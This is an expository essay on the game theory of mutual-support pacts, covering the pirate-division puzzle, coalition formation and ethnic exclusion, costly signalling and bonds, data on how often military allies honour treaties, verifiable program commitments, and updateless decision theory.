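Alexander's pirate captain, who bought two votes for $20 each, comes from an older puzzle. *A Puzzle for Pirates* (Stewart, 1999) gives the rules. The fiercest pirate proposes how to divide 100 gold coins, and everyone votes, including him. If at least half vote yes, they divide the coins as he proposed. Otherwise they throw him overboard and the next fiercest makes a proposal. Every pirate cares most about staying alive and then about gold, but if he gets the same number of coins either way, he prefers to see somebody go overboard.

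A is the fiercest of five pirates and E is the meekest. We can find what A should propose by starting with the last two pirates and working backwards.

| Pirates left | A | B | C | D | E | Who votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | | | 100 | 0 | D |
| 3 | | | 99 | 0 | 1 | C, E |
| 4 | | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B, D |
| 5 | 98 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A, C, E |

With two pirates left, D's own vote is half the votes, so he keeps everything. With three left, C needs one more vote and buys E's for one coin, because E would get nothing from D. With four left, B buys D's vote for one coin, because D would get nothing from C. With all five, A needs two more votes and buys C's and E's for one coin each, because both would get nothing from B. So A keeps 98 coins, although the other four could outvote him.

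The crew might even do worse. The Big Questions' *Are You Smarter Than Google?* (2015), a series of blog posts on the ten-pirate version, points out that the fiercest pirate could also propose to keep all 100 coins, and everyone could vote yes. If each pirate expects the rest to approve, his own vote changes nothing, so he has no reason to vote no. The usual solution assumes that people vote for the result they prefer even when their vote makes no difference.

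A reader of *Game Theory As A Dark Art* thought that the first mate of a real pirate crew would simply propose killing the captain and splitting the money evenly. Suppose B, C, D and E agree to do this and take 25 coins each. They vote down A's offer and throw him overboard. B proposes next, and he can offer D one coin and keep 99. D accepts, since he would get nothing from C. C and E get nothing, when A would have given them a coin each. If C and E foresee this, they will vote for A's offer and the agreement will fail.

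The agreement therefore has to bind B to propose the equal split. Breaking his word would gain him 74 coins, so he needs a bond larger than that. If he proposes 25 each, D and E will vote for it without any pressure, because they would get only 0 and 1 from C. The agreement also has to bind the voters while A is still alive. Otherwise A can offer C and E 26 coins each and keep 48 for himself. He would offer them up to 50 each to save his life, so the voters need bonds of about 25.

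Stewart excludes all this by assuming that no pirate trusts the others to keep a bargain. A reader of Steve Landsburg's blog, The Big Questions, asked whether the second pirate could promise two coins to everyone who rejected the first offer. Landsburg answered that he could not, because pirates can't commit themselves to act against their own interests. If B could make that promise to C, D and E, he would pay six coins and keep 94, and C and E would still do better than under A's offer. So the members of a pact have to commit to a division of the coins as well as to rejecting the offer, but one of them may be able to get the others to accept a division almost as lopsided as the one they are rejecting.

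### Choosing a victim

Pirates can divide their coins equally, but in a story Alexander told on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, a group has to divide a risk of death. Ten castaways in a lifeboat have run out of food and agree to draw lots to decide whom to eat. Before anyone draws, Albert shouts that they should all eat Bob. This cuts the risk for everyone but Bob from one in ten to zero, and the nine of them overpower him.

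When the nine people in the boat need another victim, they all shout at once, and each names somebody different, so no majority forms. By the next morning eight of them have settled on Charlotte because she is the only blonde. Nobody cares about hair colour, but it is the most obvious way to divide nine people into eight and one. After that, no focal point is left. Daniel wants to eat Erica because she is the only Canadian, Erica wants to eat the only Episcopalian, and everybody else proposes some other rule that spares themselves.

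Six of the ten castaways survive until the rescue. A person who had no idea beforehand whom the others would pick faced a 40% risk of death, the same as with four rounds of lots. Naming victims saved no more lives than drawing lots would have, but it shifted the risk onto people who were easy to single out. Someone who knows he has no unusual traits may therefore prefer it to a lottery, even if he bears no ill will towards anyone.

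Alexander suggested that racism and nationalism might partly work like this. *Why Ethnic Politics and "Pork" Tend to Go Together* (Fearon 1999) makes a related argument about coalitions that form to capture "pork", meaning government jobs, contracts and other benefits that leave less for others when one person takes some. If 100 people share $10,000 equally, they get $100 each, but if 51 of them take all of it, those 51 get about $196 each. The winners want to keep their numbers down, so they need a way to tell who belongs. If anybody can qualify by joining a party or professing a belief, the coalition soon grows until each member gets little. Ethnicity makes a better barrier because it depends on a person's parents and can't easily be changed.

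Fearon's barrier keeps others out after the majority has won, whereas Charlotte's hair helped the majority find one another. Caselli and Coleman (2001) modelled this exclusion formally in *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict*. In their account, the losers try to join the winning group, for instance by applying for land titles or government posts. Differences of skin colour make this very hard, but differences of language or religion are weaker barriers because families can learn the language or convert within a generation or two. Huber (2014) applied similar reasoning to elections in *Ethnicity or class?*. Where many voters are poor, a party of the poor would have to spread its winnings thinly, so poor voters may prefer a smaller ethnic coalition.

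The evidence fits these theories but doesn't test them very directly. Caselli and Coleman cite a study by Collier and Hoeffler, who found civil conflict more likely in countries where the largest ethnic group makes up 45% to 90% of the population. A group of that size is strong enough to win and leaves enough people out to make winning worthwhile. But the model depends on how easily members of different groups can tell each other apart, and hardly any data existed on that. They also cite an experiment by Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides, in which subjects sorted people by race when there was no other visible marker. When the people wore the jerseys of two basketball teams, subjects were as likely to sort them by jersey as by race. As in the lifeboat, the mark seems to matter because it is visible, though outside the laboratory people can change their shirts.

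Fear can also drive people into such a coalition. Caselli and Coleman show that a group that would rather live in peace may join an aggressive alliance because it expects another to form without it. A castaway who would rather not join any coalition has the same reason to shout Charlotte's name before the others settle on his.

### The price of joining a club

Back on land, Alexander's survivors start clubs. The only rule of Daniel's Backscratchers Club is that members must favour other members over outsiders whenever they can. Joining is free and brings favours from every existing member, so the whole town joins. The club is then useless because there are no outsiders left.

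Erica tries again with a club that charges $100 a year and requires members to wear a silly purple hat and ride naked round a hill every February. She hopes the burden will keep some people out. Alexander saw three possible outcomes: too few people join for the club to matter, so many join that everyone else has to join too, or the outsiders form a rival club and discriminate against the members in return.

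Suppose a town of 100 people has $12,000 worth of favours to hand out each year, or $120 per person, and club members keep all of it for themselves. If membership costs $100, the last person to join still gains $20, so everybody joins. They each end up with $20 instead of the $120 they had before the club existed, and Erica collects $10,000. If membership costs $150, people join until there are 80 members. Each member pays $150 and receives $150 in favours, so only Erica gains.

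A cost that is the same for everyone therefore limits numbers only by using up the benefit. Members come out ahead when the requirements cost them little and cost other people a lot. Suppose there are no dues, and 40 townspeople would accept the hat and the ride for $10 each, while the other 60 would need $400. The 40 join and get favours worth $300 each. A 41st member would get about $293, which is too little for any of the 60 to join. Such a requirement limits membership as Fearon's ethnic marker does, but less securely, since people may come to mind the requirement more or less than they did.

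Groups can also demand sacrifices from new members to deter free riders, rather than to keep spoils for a few. Caselli and Coleman summarise work by the economist Eli Berman, who argued that radical religious militias demand extreme sacrifices to solve the free-rider problem in what they provide for their own members. A mutual-support pact could require a sacrifice on entry for the same reason, but a bond is usually kinder. Loyal members never get back what they sacrifice on entry, whereas members lose a bond only if they break their word or are wrongly accused of breaking it. An entry sacrifice works better when nobody can see who is shirking.

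In Alexander's third version, Frank disguises his club as a charity for orphans. The disguise attracts people who care about orphans and makes it harder for outsiders to object. The club eventually takes over the world, so membership is again worth nothing. Heather then announces that using the word "orphan" as a metaphor harms real orphans. About half the members refuse to change the way they talk, and the other half push them aside. A club that includes everyone can split again over a new requirement, for much the same reason that Ann and Ben can always outvote Carl.

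Alexander offered these stories as thought experiments. He said that sociologists must have written about such things, but that he had trouble finding their work and wrote the essay without citations. Fearon's and Berman's arguments give some support to parts of the essay. The stories show that exclusion doesn't require hatred, but they can't show how much real discrimination arises this way.

### Defending everyone

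These groups are all dividing something scarce, so each extra member leaves less for the others. Protection needn't be scarce in this way, as Gowder pointed out, so a mutual-support pact has less reason to turn people away. But it still has to divide the work. For example, the five members each gain 10 if three of them resist, and each resister loses 2. If they take turns, each gets 8.8 on average. Three of them could instead vote to make the other two resist every time, and take turns filling the third place themselves. The three would then average 9.33 each, and the two would get 8. The two have reason to complain, but they still do far better than the zero they would get without a pact.

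The usual argument for defending every member is that anyone might be attacked next. Suppose an enemy attacks one of the five members each year. A victim who gets no help loses 40. If the other four help, she loses nothing and each of them spends 5. Without the pact, a member who is as likely as anyone else to be attacked loses 8 a year on average. With it, she spends 5 in four years out of five, or 4 a year on average, so she is better off even if the pact never deters an attack.

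This argument works best before people know who is in danger. The ten castaways could all have gained some security by agreeing at the start not to name a victim and to defend anyone who was named. Once it is clear that Charlotte's hair marks her out, the other eight have no selfish reason to agree. The same is true of the small religions that dislike one another. If they wait until the first attack to decide whether to defend its victim, they will already know who the victim is.

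Stewart's article includes a case in which people defend a stranger because they would be next. Stephen Omohundro asked what would happen if 500 pirates, numbered from the meekest up, had to share the 100 coins. When 203 pirates are left, number 203 can't buy enough votes and will go overboard whatever he proposes. He therefore votes for anything number 204 suggests, without payment, because he will die if number 204 does. Numbers 203 and 204 are willing to throw number 205 overboard, because they know they will be safe once it is number 204's turn. With all 500 on board, the first 44 to propose die. Number 456 survives because the 127 pirates just below him would die if he did, so they all vote for him without payment.

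A mutual-defence pact has the same weakness when some members are safe. In the example of the yearly attack, a member needs at least a one in nine chance of being the victim to benefit from the pact. Someone with a 5% chance loses an average of 2 a year without the pact and would spend 4.75 with it. If the pact deters nine out of ten attacks, she spends less than 0.5 a year and gains by joining. A member who is never at risk would still spend 0.5 a year and get nothing in return, so the others would have to pay her at least that much to join.

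Large differences in power are harder to deal with. Fréchette and colleagues also studied a game in which one player has three votes and four others have one each, and it takes four votes to win. The strong player needs only one partner, while the weak players can win without him only if all four stick together. When players announce their demands in turn, the theory predicts that the strong player will be on the winning side about 97% of the time, taking three quarters of the money and leaving a quarter for his partner. Four weak players who stick together also get a quarter each, so none of them loses by joining him instead. He can break their pact by offering any one of them slightly more than a quarter.

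Protection may also change how members behave. Suppose a member can gain 3 by provoking the enemy, with a 50% chance of causing an extra attack. On her own, she would expect to lose 20, so she doesn't provoke it. Under the pact, the others will defend her and she loses nothing, so she goes ahead. The other four then lose 10 between them, on average, for her gain of 3. Economists call this moral hazard. The best-known example is insurance, where people who are covered for a loss may take less care to avoid it.

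The members could discourage provocation by charging everyone they defend a fee of 7, whatever the cause of the attack, and dividing it among the helpers. Provoking an attack would then cost a member 3.5 on average, which is more than she gains from it. An innocent victim has to pay as well, but 7 is much less than 40, and members who face equal risks get back as much in fees as they pay over the years. If the members instead refused to help anyone who provoked an attack, they would have to argue about blame while one of them was under attack. The enemy would claim that every victim provoked it, and each member could save 5 by agreeing.

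## How a commitment is made believable

Before an attack, a member loses nothing by saying that she will defend the others. Members who plan to stay at home say it as well as those who mean it, because both are better off if they are believed, so listeners learn very little from the words alone. To be believed, a member has to do something that she wouldn't do if she meant to back out, or something that makes backing out a bad choice for her.

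The members of a pact have to convince both each other and the opponent, who need to know different things. In the five-member example, the opponent has reason to give up once he expects any three members to resist, no matter which three. A member risking a loss of 2 wants to know whether particular people will resist with her. If the members trust each other but the opponent doubts them, he attacks, and they have to fight when a more visible pact might have deterred him. If he believes in the pact but they don't, it protects them only until he tests it. Members may also want to hide some of the evidence from him, because leaders in Cason and Mui's experiments often took revenge on a responder they had seen resisting.

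### Costs paid now and costs paid on backing down

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to show other states that they are serious. They can sink costs, which means spending resources at once, for example by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through. A leader ties his hands when he makes a public promise and expects voters to punish him for breaking it. Fearon called this punishment an audience cost.

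Suppose an opponent wants to take something from a member of a group. A steadfast member values it at 20, and an irresolute one at 5. Fighting him off lowers a member's payoff by 8, so the steadfast member would fight and the irresolute one would give in. The opponent would leave a member alone if he knew the member would fight, but he can't tell which kind he is facing.

If he stays away, the steadfast member saves the 8 she would lose in a fight, and the irresolute member saves the 5 she would otherwise lose. A member who publicly burns 6 to keep him away therefore gains only if she is steadfast, so he can infer that she would fight. Both kinds of member would be willing to burn 4, so he could not tell from that whether she would fight.

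Suppose she instead accepts a penalty of 4, which she pays only if she gives in. Giving in would then cost an irresolute member 9, while fighting costs 8, so even an irresolute member would fight. The opponent no longer needs to know which kind of member she is, because both kinds would fight. She also pays nothing if he stays away. A penalty of 2 would be too small, because an irresolute member would accept it and still give in.

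Tying one's hands is riskier if the opponent attacks anyway, perhaps because he never heard about the penalty. An irresolute member then has to fight and lose 8, when she could have given in and lost 5. Fearon's model has a similar trade-off: leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but being able to tie their hands makes war more likely. In his equilibria, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

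Many real measures both impose a sunk cost and reduce the incentive to back down. Mobilising an army, for example, costs money whatever happens next, but it also makes fighting easier. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more types of cost. Instalment costs fall due over time whatever the party does, like the upkeep of a foreign garrison. A party pays reducible costs at the outset but recovers some of the value if it follows through, as a country does when it builds bomb shelters and then goes to war. In Quek's experiments, all four types could make a commitment more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

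A bond gives a member of a pact a reason to resist an attack, because she loses the bond if she gives in. A sacrifice made on joining may show that she valued the pact at the time, but it is a sunk cost, so it gives her no further reason to resist when the attack comes.

### Four ways to tie one's hands

The most direct way to commit to not retreating is to make retreat impossible, as an army does by burning the bridge behind it. Nobody then has to judge whether the army kept its word or penalize it for retreating. But members of a pact usually defect by doing nothing, and they can't remove that option. Governments partly solve this problem by stationing troops on an ally's territory, where an invader would have to attack them. This makes staying out of a war harder but not impossible, because the government could still withdraw the troops in time or accept their loss without fighting. Destroying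 an option also leaves no way to correct a mistake, such as burning the bridge after a false alarm.

A bond is more flexible, because a member can still break her word if keeping it would be a disaster. But somebody has to hold the bond and decide when she forfeits it. If the other members hold it, they may be tempted to accuse her falsely and keep the money. A neutral holder has less reason to do that, but the opponent can still offer to reimburse her for the forfeited bond.

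Suppose all five members have posted bonds of 3, no effort fails, and three resisters are enough. A member who thinks the other four will resist saves 2 by staying at home and forfeits 3, so she will stay at home for any bribe above 1. If the opponent secretly makes this offer to three members, and each believes she is the only one, he defeats the whole pact for little more than 3. The members would have gained 40 between them. If he can make secret offers, they need either much larger bonds or some way to find out about the offers.

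A member can also delegate the decision to someone who will want to carry out the commitment, or who can't easily refuse. If allies put their troops under a joint commander before a war, a government that wants to stay out has to recall its troops publicly, instead of just not sending any. But governments usually keep the power to recall their troops, and outsiders can't see what private instructions they have given. A commander with rigid orders may also do harm in a situation nobody foresaw.

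Some evidence suggests that preparing together helps to deter attacks. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) summarises a study in which the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and her co-authors analysed alliances and disputes from 1816 to 2000. States whose alliances involved a high level of peacetime military coordination were 23% less likely to be the target of a militarised dispute than states whose alliances required little. The coordination may not explain the whole difference, because allies who already intend to defend each other have more reason to train together. The study also found that a weak ally deterred attackers better if its foreign policy was similar to its partner's, and that an ally with a different foreign policy needed to be strong.

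A member can make a commitment believable by staking her reputation on it, without a deposit or a commander. If she breaks her word, she will have trouble finding partners later and will lose the value of future pacts. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that this requires accurate monitoring, so that others can find out who broke a promise, and patient players, who care about what happens years from now. A threat that might destroy her weakens her motive to keep her word, because she may doubt that she will survive to need new partners.

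Evidence on alliances suggests that a bad reputation makes it harder to find allies, but perhaps not hard enough to deter states from breaking agreements. According to *Previous commitments & future promises*, Gibler found in 2008 that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances. Yet states sometimes sign with unreliable partners. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* explains this as a way of spreading risk: a state that doubts its partners signs with several of them. A treaty-breaker who can still join such a group has lost less than the theory implies. Some political scientists also doubt that leaders in a crisis rely much on an opponent's past conduct when they can look at its present power and interests.

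### Talk that works without binding anyone

A person can sometimes change what others do without a bond or a reputation. In *Game Theory As A Dark Art*, Alexander describes the television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant gets all of it, and if both steal, neither gets anything. They can talk before choosing, and normally promise to split. In one episode, a contestant named Nick told his opponent that he was going to steal, but would hand over half the money after the show if the opponent split.

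If the opponent believes that Nick will steal, he gets nothing by stealing too. If he splits, he gets half the pot as long as Nick keeps his promise, so even a little trust makes splitting worthwhile. The announcement was easy to believe because a selfish player would steal anyway. But nothing bound Nick to steal or to share. His opponent split, and Nick had also chosen to split.

The tactic would have failed if the opponent had guessed that Nick would split. Let *s* be the probability the opponent gives to Nick secretly splitting, and *t* the probability he gives to Nick sharing the money if Nick steals. If the opponent steals, he gets the whole pot with probability *s*. If he splits, he gets half of it with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*t*. Splitting therefore earns him more on average only if *t* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). When *s* is 10%, *t* must be just over 11%. When *s* is one third,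 *t* must be more than 50%, and when *s* is one half, no amount of trust is enough. Alexander added that an opponent who felt sure Nick would cheat him might steal out of spite.

He preferred a plan suggested by a LessWrong reader. Just as their time to talk runs out, one player asks the other to flip a coin in full view. If it lands heads, the person who flipped it steals and the other splits, and if it lands tails they do the reverse. Each has an even chance of winning the whole pot. The loser gets nothing whether he splits or steals, so he neither gains nor loses by breaking the agreement, and this plan also depends on the absence of spite.

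A public lottery could do even more for a mutual-support pact that needs exactly three of its five members to resist. Each of the three already wants to do her part if she expects the other two to do theirs, so the lottery only has to settle which three resist. Nick's announcement is harder to copy. People believed he would steal because he stood to gain by stealing, but a pact often needs people to believe that a member will do something she would rather avoid.

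### When others can't see clearly

The usual argument for committing first assumes that the other side sees the commitment perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first can vanish if there is even a slight chance that the other side misperceives the move.

Suppose preparing to retaliate lowers a group's payoff by 1, and being attacked lowers it by another 2 whether or not the group has prepared. The attacker gains 1 by attacking an unprepared group, loses 1 by attacking a prepared one, and gets 0 by staying away. If he can see exactly what the group has done, the group prepares and he stays away. The group then loses 1 instead of the 2 it would have lost by not preparing.

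Now suppose he watches through binoculars and misreads what he sees one time in a hundred. If he is certain that the group has prepared, he will blame the binoculars when he sees no preparations, and he will stay away. But then the group can save 1 by not preparing, so he has no reason to be certain. If neither side chooses at random, the only equilibrium is for the group not to prepare and for the attacker to attack, just as they would if he couldn't see anything.

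Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ruling out random choices. They proved that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which players randomise and the outcome is close to the one with perfect observation when the error is small. In the example with the binoculars, the group prepares 99% of the time. At that rate, when the attacker sees no preparations, a misreading is as likely as a real lapse, so he doesn't mind whether he attacks. If he attacks in about 51% of such cases, the group has just enough reason to keep preparing. It loses 1.01 on average, hardly more than before. They also showed that, under one theory of how players choose among equilibria, players choose this one.

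The experimental evidence favours the reply. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, players took part in four versions of a game like one of Bagwell's, with signals of different quality. Once they had some experience, their behaviour didn't support his prediction. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the theory to many players. Unless the payoffs are specially balanced, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation survives a small amount of noise, though not necessarily the one the group would like best.

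A similar problem arises when it is costly to observe the first mover. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, showed that in many standard games even a small observation cost can destroy the value of commitment. An attacker who is sure that the group has prepared has no reason to check, and a group that expects no check won't prepare. They found that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational, for example if they occasionally make mistakes. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studied contests in which the second player chooses how precisely to observe, at a cost, and found that one equilibrium, again with random choices, preserves the full value of commitment.

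In practice, a commitment that others see imperfectly can still work, but only if they have some reason to keep checking it. This also applies within a pact. If the members are so sure of each other that nobody verifies that the bonds are in place, some may stop paying them.

### Recognising people who will cooperate

So far a member has had to prove that she is bound by a particular arrangement. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked whether people can benefit simply from being cooperative, if others can partly tell who is. He considered people who meet in pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. A cooperator, whom he called a constrained maximiser, cooperates with those she recognises as fellow cooperators and defects against everyone else. An exploiter always does whatever is best for himself at the time.

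A player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, *u*″ if both cooperate, *u*′ if both defect, and 0 if the other player exploits her. Let *r* be the share of cooperators in the population. When two cooperators meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a cooperator meets an exploiter, the exploiter takes advantage of the cooperator with probability *q*, and otherwise both defect.

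A cooperator can always count on *u*′ as a starting point. Meeting another cooperator adds *u*″ − *u*′ when they recognise each other, and meeting an exploiter costs her *u*′ when he fools her. On average she gets:

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′

An exploiter gets *u*′ except when he meets a cooperator and fools her, which raises his payoff to 1. On average he gets:

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′)

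The cooperative disposition pays if the first amount is larger than the second. Taking *u*′ from both and dividing by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′))

The first term on the right compares what an exploiter gains by fooling a cooperator with what two cooperators gain by working together. The second term accounts for the risk of meeting exploiters, and it falls to zero as everyone becomes a cooperator. With *u*″ = 2/3, *u*′ = 1/3 and *r* = 1/2, the terms are 2 and 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If exploiters fool a cooperator 10% of the time, she must succeed in cooperating with more than 30% of the other cooperators she meets.

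*p* must be more than eleven times *q* when one person in ten is a cooperator, but only a little more than twice *q* when nine in ten are. Cooperators who are a small minority among exploiters therefore need much better judgement than those in a majority, unless they can arrange to meet each other more often than they would by chance.

The condition also limits whom the argument covers. As *u*″ falls towards *u*′, the required ratio grows without limit, so nobody has a reason to become cooperative towards people who have little to offer. A con man who can fool almost everyone faces a high *q*, so exploiting people is the better choice for him.

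Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the model to include accidental exploitation, which could happen if only one of two cooperators recognises the other. He also examined what values *p* and *q* can take. They are unlikely to be independent, since a person who trusts others more readily will find more cooperators but also fall for more exploiters. Even after these repairs, Franssen considered the argument defective. In his view, it may apply only to a single rational person entering a population of people who just follow rules. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, *r* depends on their choices, so none of them can take it as given. Philosophers also dispute Gauthier's claim that it is rational to act on any disposition that it is rational to have.

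In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can work as commitments. A person who gets angry will punish a cheat even when she loses more than she recovers by doing so, and a person who would feel guilty won't cheat even when nobody would find out. If others can see these tendencies in her face, voice or habits, they have reason to trust her and to avoid provoking her. Such signs, blushing for example, are informative because people find them hard to fake.

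Exploiters, however, gain by imitating the signs. Suppose a cooperator must give up 1/30 of her payoff units to find out whether a partner is a mimic. With Gauthier's payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3, and before subtracting that 1/30, examining him raises her payoff from 0 to 1/3 if he is a mimic and changes nothing if he is not. Examining partners is therefore worthwhile only if more than one in ten is a mimic. If there are fewer, cooperators stop checking and mimics do better than they do, but if there are more, every cooperator checks and mimics lose their advantage. The population tends towards about nine cooperators for every mimic, so honest people can do well even though mimics never disappear.

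Frank's mechanism suits small groups whose members meet face to face, because an opponent who has only heard about a pact can't read its members' expressions. Governments and companies have no facial expressions, though their leaders may show emotion involuntarily.

### How often allies keep their word

Military alliances provide the longest record of whether members honour pacts of mutual support. To measure their reliability, researchers go through a list of wars, identify the states that had an ally, and check whether the treaty required the ally to act and what it did. Early studies concluded that allies joined the war only about a quarter of the time.

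Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions, and that some don't require any fighting. In the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, the United States had promised to defend members only against communist aggression, so the treaty didn't oblige it to help Pakistan against India in 1971, although a separate agreement with Pakistan did. When Leeds, Long and Mitchell compared each ally's conduct with its actual promise, they found that allies kept their promises 74.5% of the time. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, again found a rate of about 75% with new data.

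Those estimates fall when more recent wars are included. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the data from 1945 to 2003 and found that allies honoured their commitments only 50% of the time, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023). For defence pacts the rate was 41.18%, or 42 of 102 cases. Storm also cites a rate of 13.95% without giving its period, but it matches 6 of the 43 defence pact cases after 1945. If that is the period, allies honoured their pacts in 36 of the 59 earlier cases.

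| Period | Defence pacts in force | Share of them tested by war | Cases | Cases in which the ally kept its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1944 | 104 | 53% | 59 | 36 (61%) |
| 1945–2003 | 178 | 19% | 43 | 6 (14%) |

The newest estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, is more favorable. They updated the data and found that allies fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. They also found lower reliability after 1945, especially for alliances of more than two states, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure for these larger alliances.

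Part of the apparent decline comes from the way researchers count. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, an ally counts as having come to its partner's aid only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. Sending weapons or warships without meeting either threshold doesn't count. By this standard, the United States didn't fulfil any alliance commitments between 1945 and 2003. Storm found only five American cases, and two of them come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it couldn't have fought for one without fighting the other.

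Another case is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys but the United States didn't join the fighting. Storm points out that most American treaties of the period only require each party to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", and don't specify how or how soon. The data also leave out attacks by non-state groups, so they don't include the only time NATO invoked its promise of collective defence, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

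More seriously, these studies can't observe wars that never happened. If a pact deters every attacker, nobody tests it, and its success doesn't appear in the data. Suppose there are 50 strong alliances whose members would help 90% of the time, and 50 weak ones whose members would help 30% of the time. The average rate is 60%. If enemies can partly tell the difference, and attack 2 of the strong alliances and 20 of the weak ones, we would expect members to help in about 35% of those cases. A researcher who looked only at wars would conclude that alliances were much less reliable than they are.

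The selection can also make alliances look more reliable. A government that doesn't want to fight may drop a treaty before war breaks out, so the broken promise is never counted. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies appear to be better allies mainly because they tend to be in peaceful environments, where other states rarely test their commitments. We therefore can't tell from wartime rates alone how reliable untested alliances would be.

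Unreliable allies can still be useful if a victim doesn't need all of them. Suppose she needs help from at least two of her four allies, and each decides independently. If each helps with probability 74.5%, she gets enough help 95% of the time. At Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rate for defence pacts, she gets it 55% of the time, and at the rate for the years after 1945, only 10%. But allies watch each other, and if one doesn't help, the others have a reason not to. When their decisions are linked in this way, spare allies protect the victim less than they would if each ally decided independently.

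### The program on show and the program that runs

Members who commit through software, as in a program equilibrium, face another version of this problem. A member can show the others a program that always helps them and then run a different one. She can also change the program after they inspect it, or run it and ignore its decision.

Schlegel and Sun describe a partial remedy called a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's hardware that is meant to keep out even the computer's owner. When a program starts there, the hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the code, which would change if anyone altered a single character, and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. In a procedure called remote attestation, another member can check the signature from far away and compare the fingerprint with that of the program she inspected. If the signature is valid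 and the fingerprints match, she knows that genuine hardware has loaded the code she read.

She still has to understand the code and trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have attacked such systems through side channels, working out secrets from traces such as the timing of memory access. An attacker who obtained the signing key this way could forge attestations for a program that wasn't running. A program may also accept updates or take instructions from a file outside the protected area. Its behaviour can then change while its fingerprint stays the same, so members have to check what the program is allowed to read as well as what it contains.

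Schlegel and Sun mainly want to use this hardware to prove that a program has deleted information. This could help members who are afraid to reveal how much they value a pact because the others might then demand more from them. Each member could send a program into a protected area, where the programs compare the members' private valuations, report only whether a proposed pact benefits everyone, and delete the rest. Schlegel and Sun think AI agents could negotiate this way, with several copies of a language model checking one another's reasoning for leaks. They cite tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which the protection slowed the computation by no more than 7%.

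Cryptography can prove some things without special hardware. A member can publish the fingerprint of a sealed decision and reveal the decision later, so everyone can check that she didn't change it. That doesn't force her to reveal it or act on it. A zero-knowledge proof lets her prove that a certain program produced a certain result without revealing the private information that went into it, so it could show that her decision followed the rule in the pact. Producing the proof takes much more computing power than running the program, which makes the method hard to use with large AI models.

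These methods cover only what happens inside a computer, but a member may have promised to send troops or to refuse a buyer's offer. The members can narrow this gap by giving the verified program control of something valuable, such as bonds held on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single member controls. The program can return each bond if its owner keeps her promise and pay it to the others if she doesn't. It can check whether a promised payment was made on the same ledger, but somebody has to tell it whether promised troops arrived, and the opponent can try to bribe that person too.

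## Updateless decision theory and the refusal of threats

Bonds, burnt bridges and verified programs make a member keep her word by changing what she can do later or what she would lose by breaking it. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a rational agent shouldn't need such devices. It follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation. If that policy was to refuse blackmailers, the agent refuses even when a blackmailer has arrived and paying him would leave it better off.

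Wei Dai set out the idea, later named updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on LessWrong on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai was asking how to write an AI's decision procedure, so he treated the agent as a program and its choice as the program's output. If somebody elsewhere runs the same program or predicts its output, that output affects what happens there too.

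### Choosing a policy instead of an act

An ordinary agent observes something, revises its beliefs, and picks the act with the highest expected value given those beliefs. An updateless agent uses its prior, the beliefs it started with, to choose the policy that would do best on average over everything that might happen. It then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the exact formulas. Let *f* be a policy, *E* a possible history of the world, and *U*(*E*) the value of that history to the agent. Let *M*(*f*, *E*) be the probability, by the agent's prior, that *E* happens if the agent follows *f*. The expected value of the policy is then the sum over all possible histories:

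EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The agent finds the policy *f*\* that makes this sum largest, and when it observes *X*, it does *f*\*(*X*). An ordinary agent waits until it has observed *X* and then chooses the act *Y* with the largest value of Σ *P*(*E* | *X*, *Y*) × *U*(*E*), where *P*(*E* | *X*, *Y*) is the probability of *E* given both the observation and the act. This second sum leaves out histories in which the agent observes something other than *X*, which the first sum includes at their full weight.

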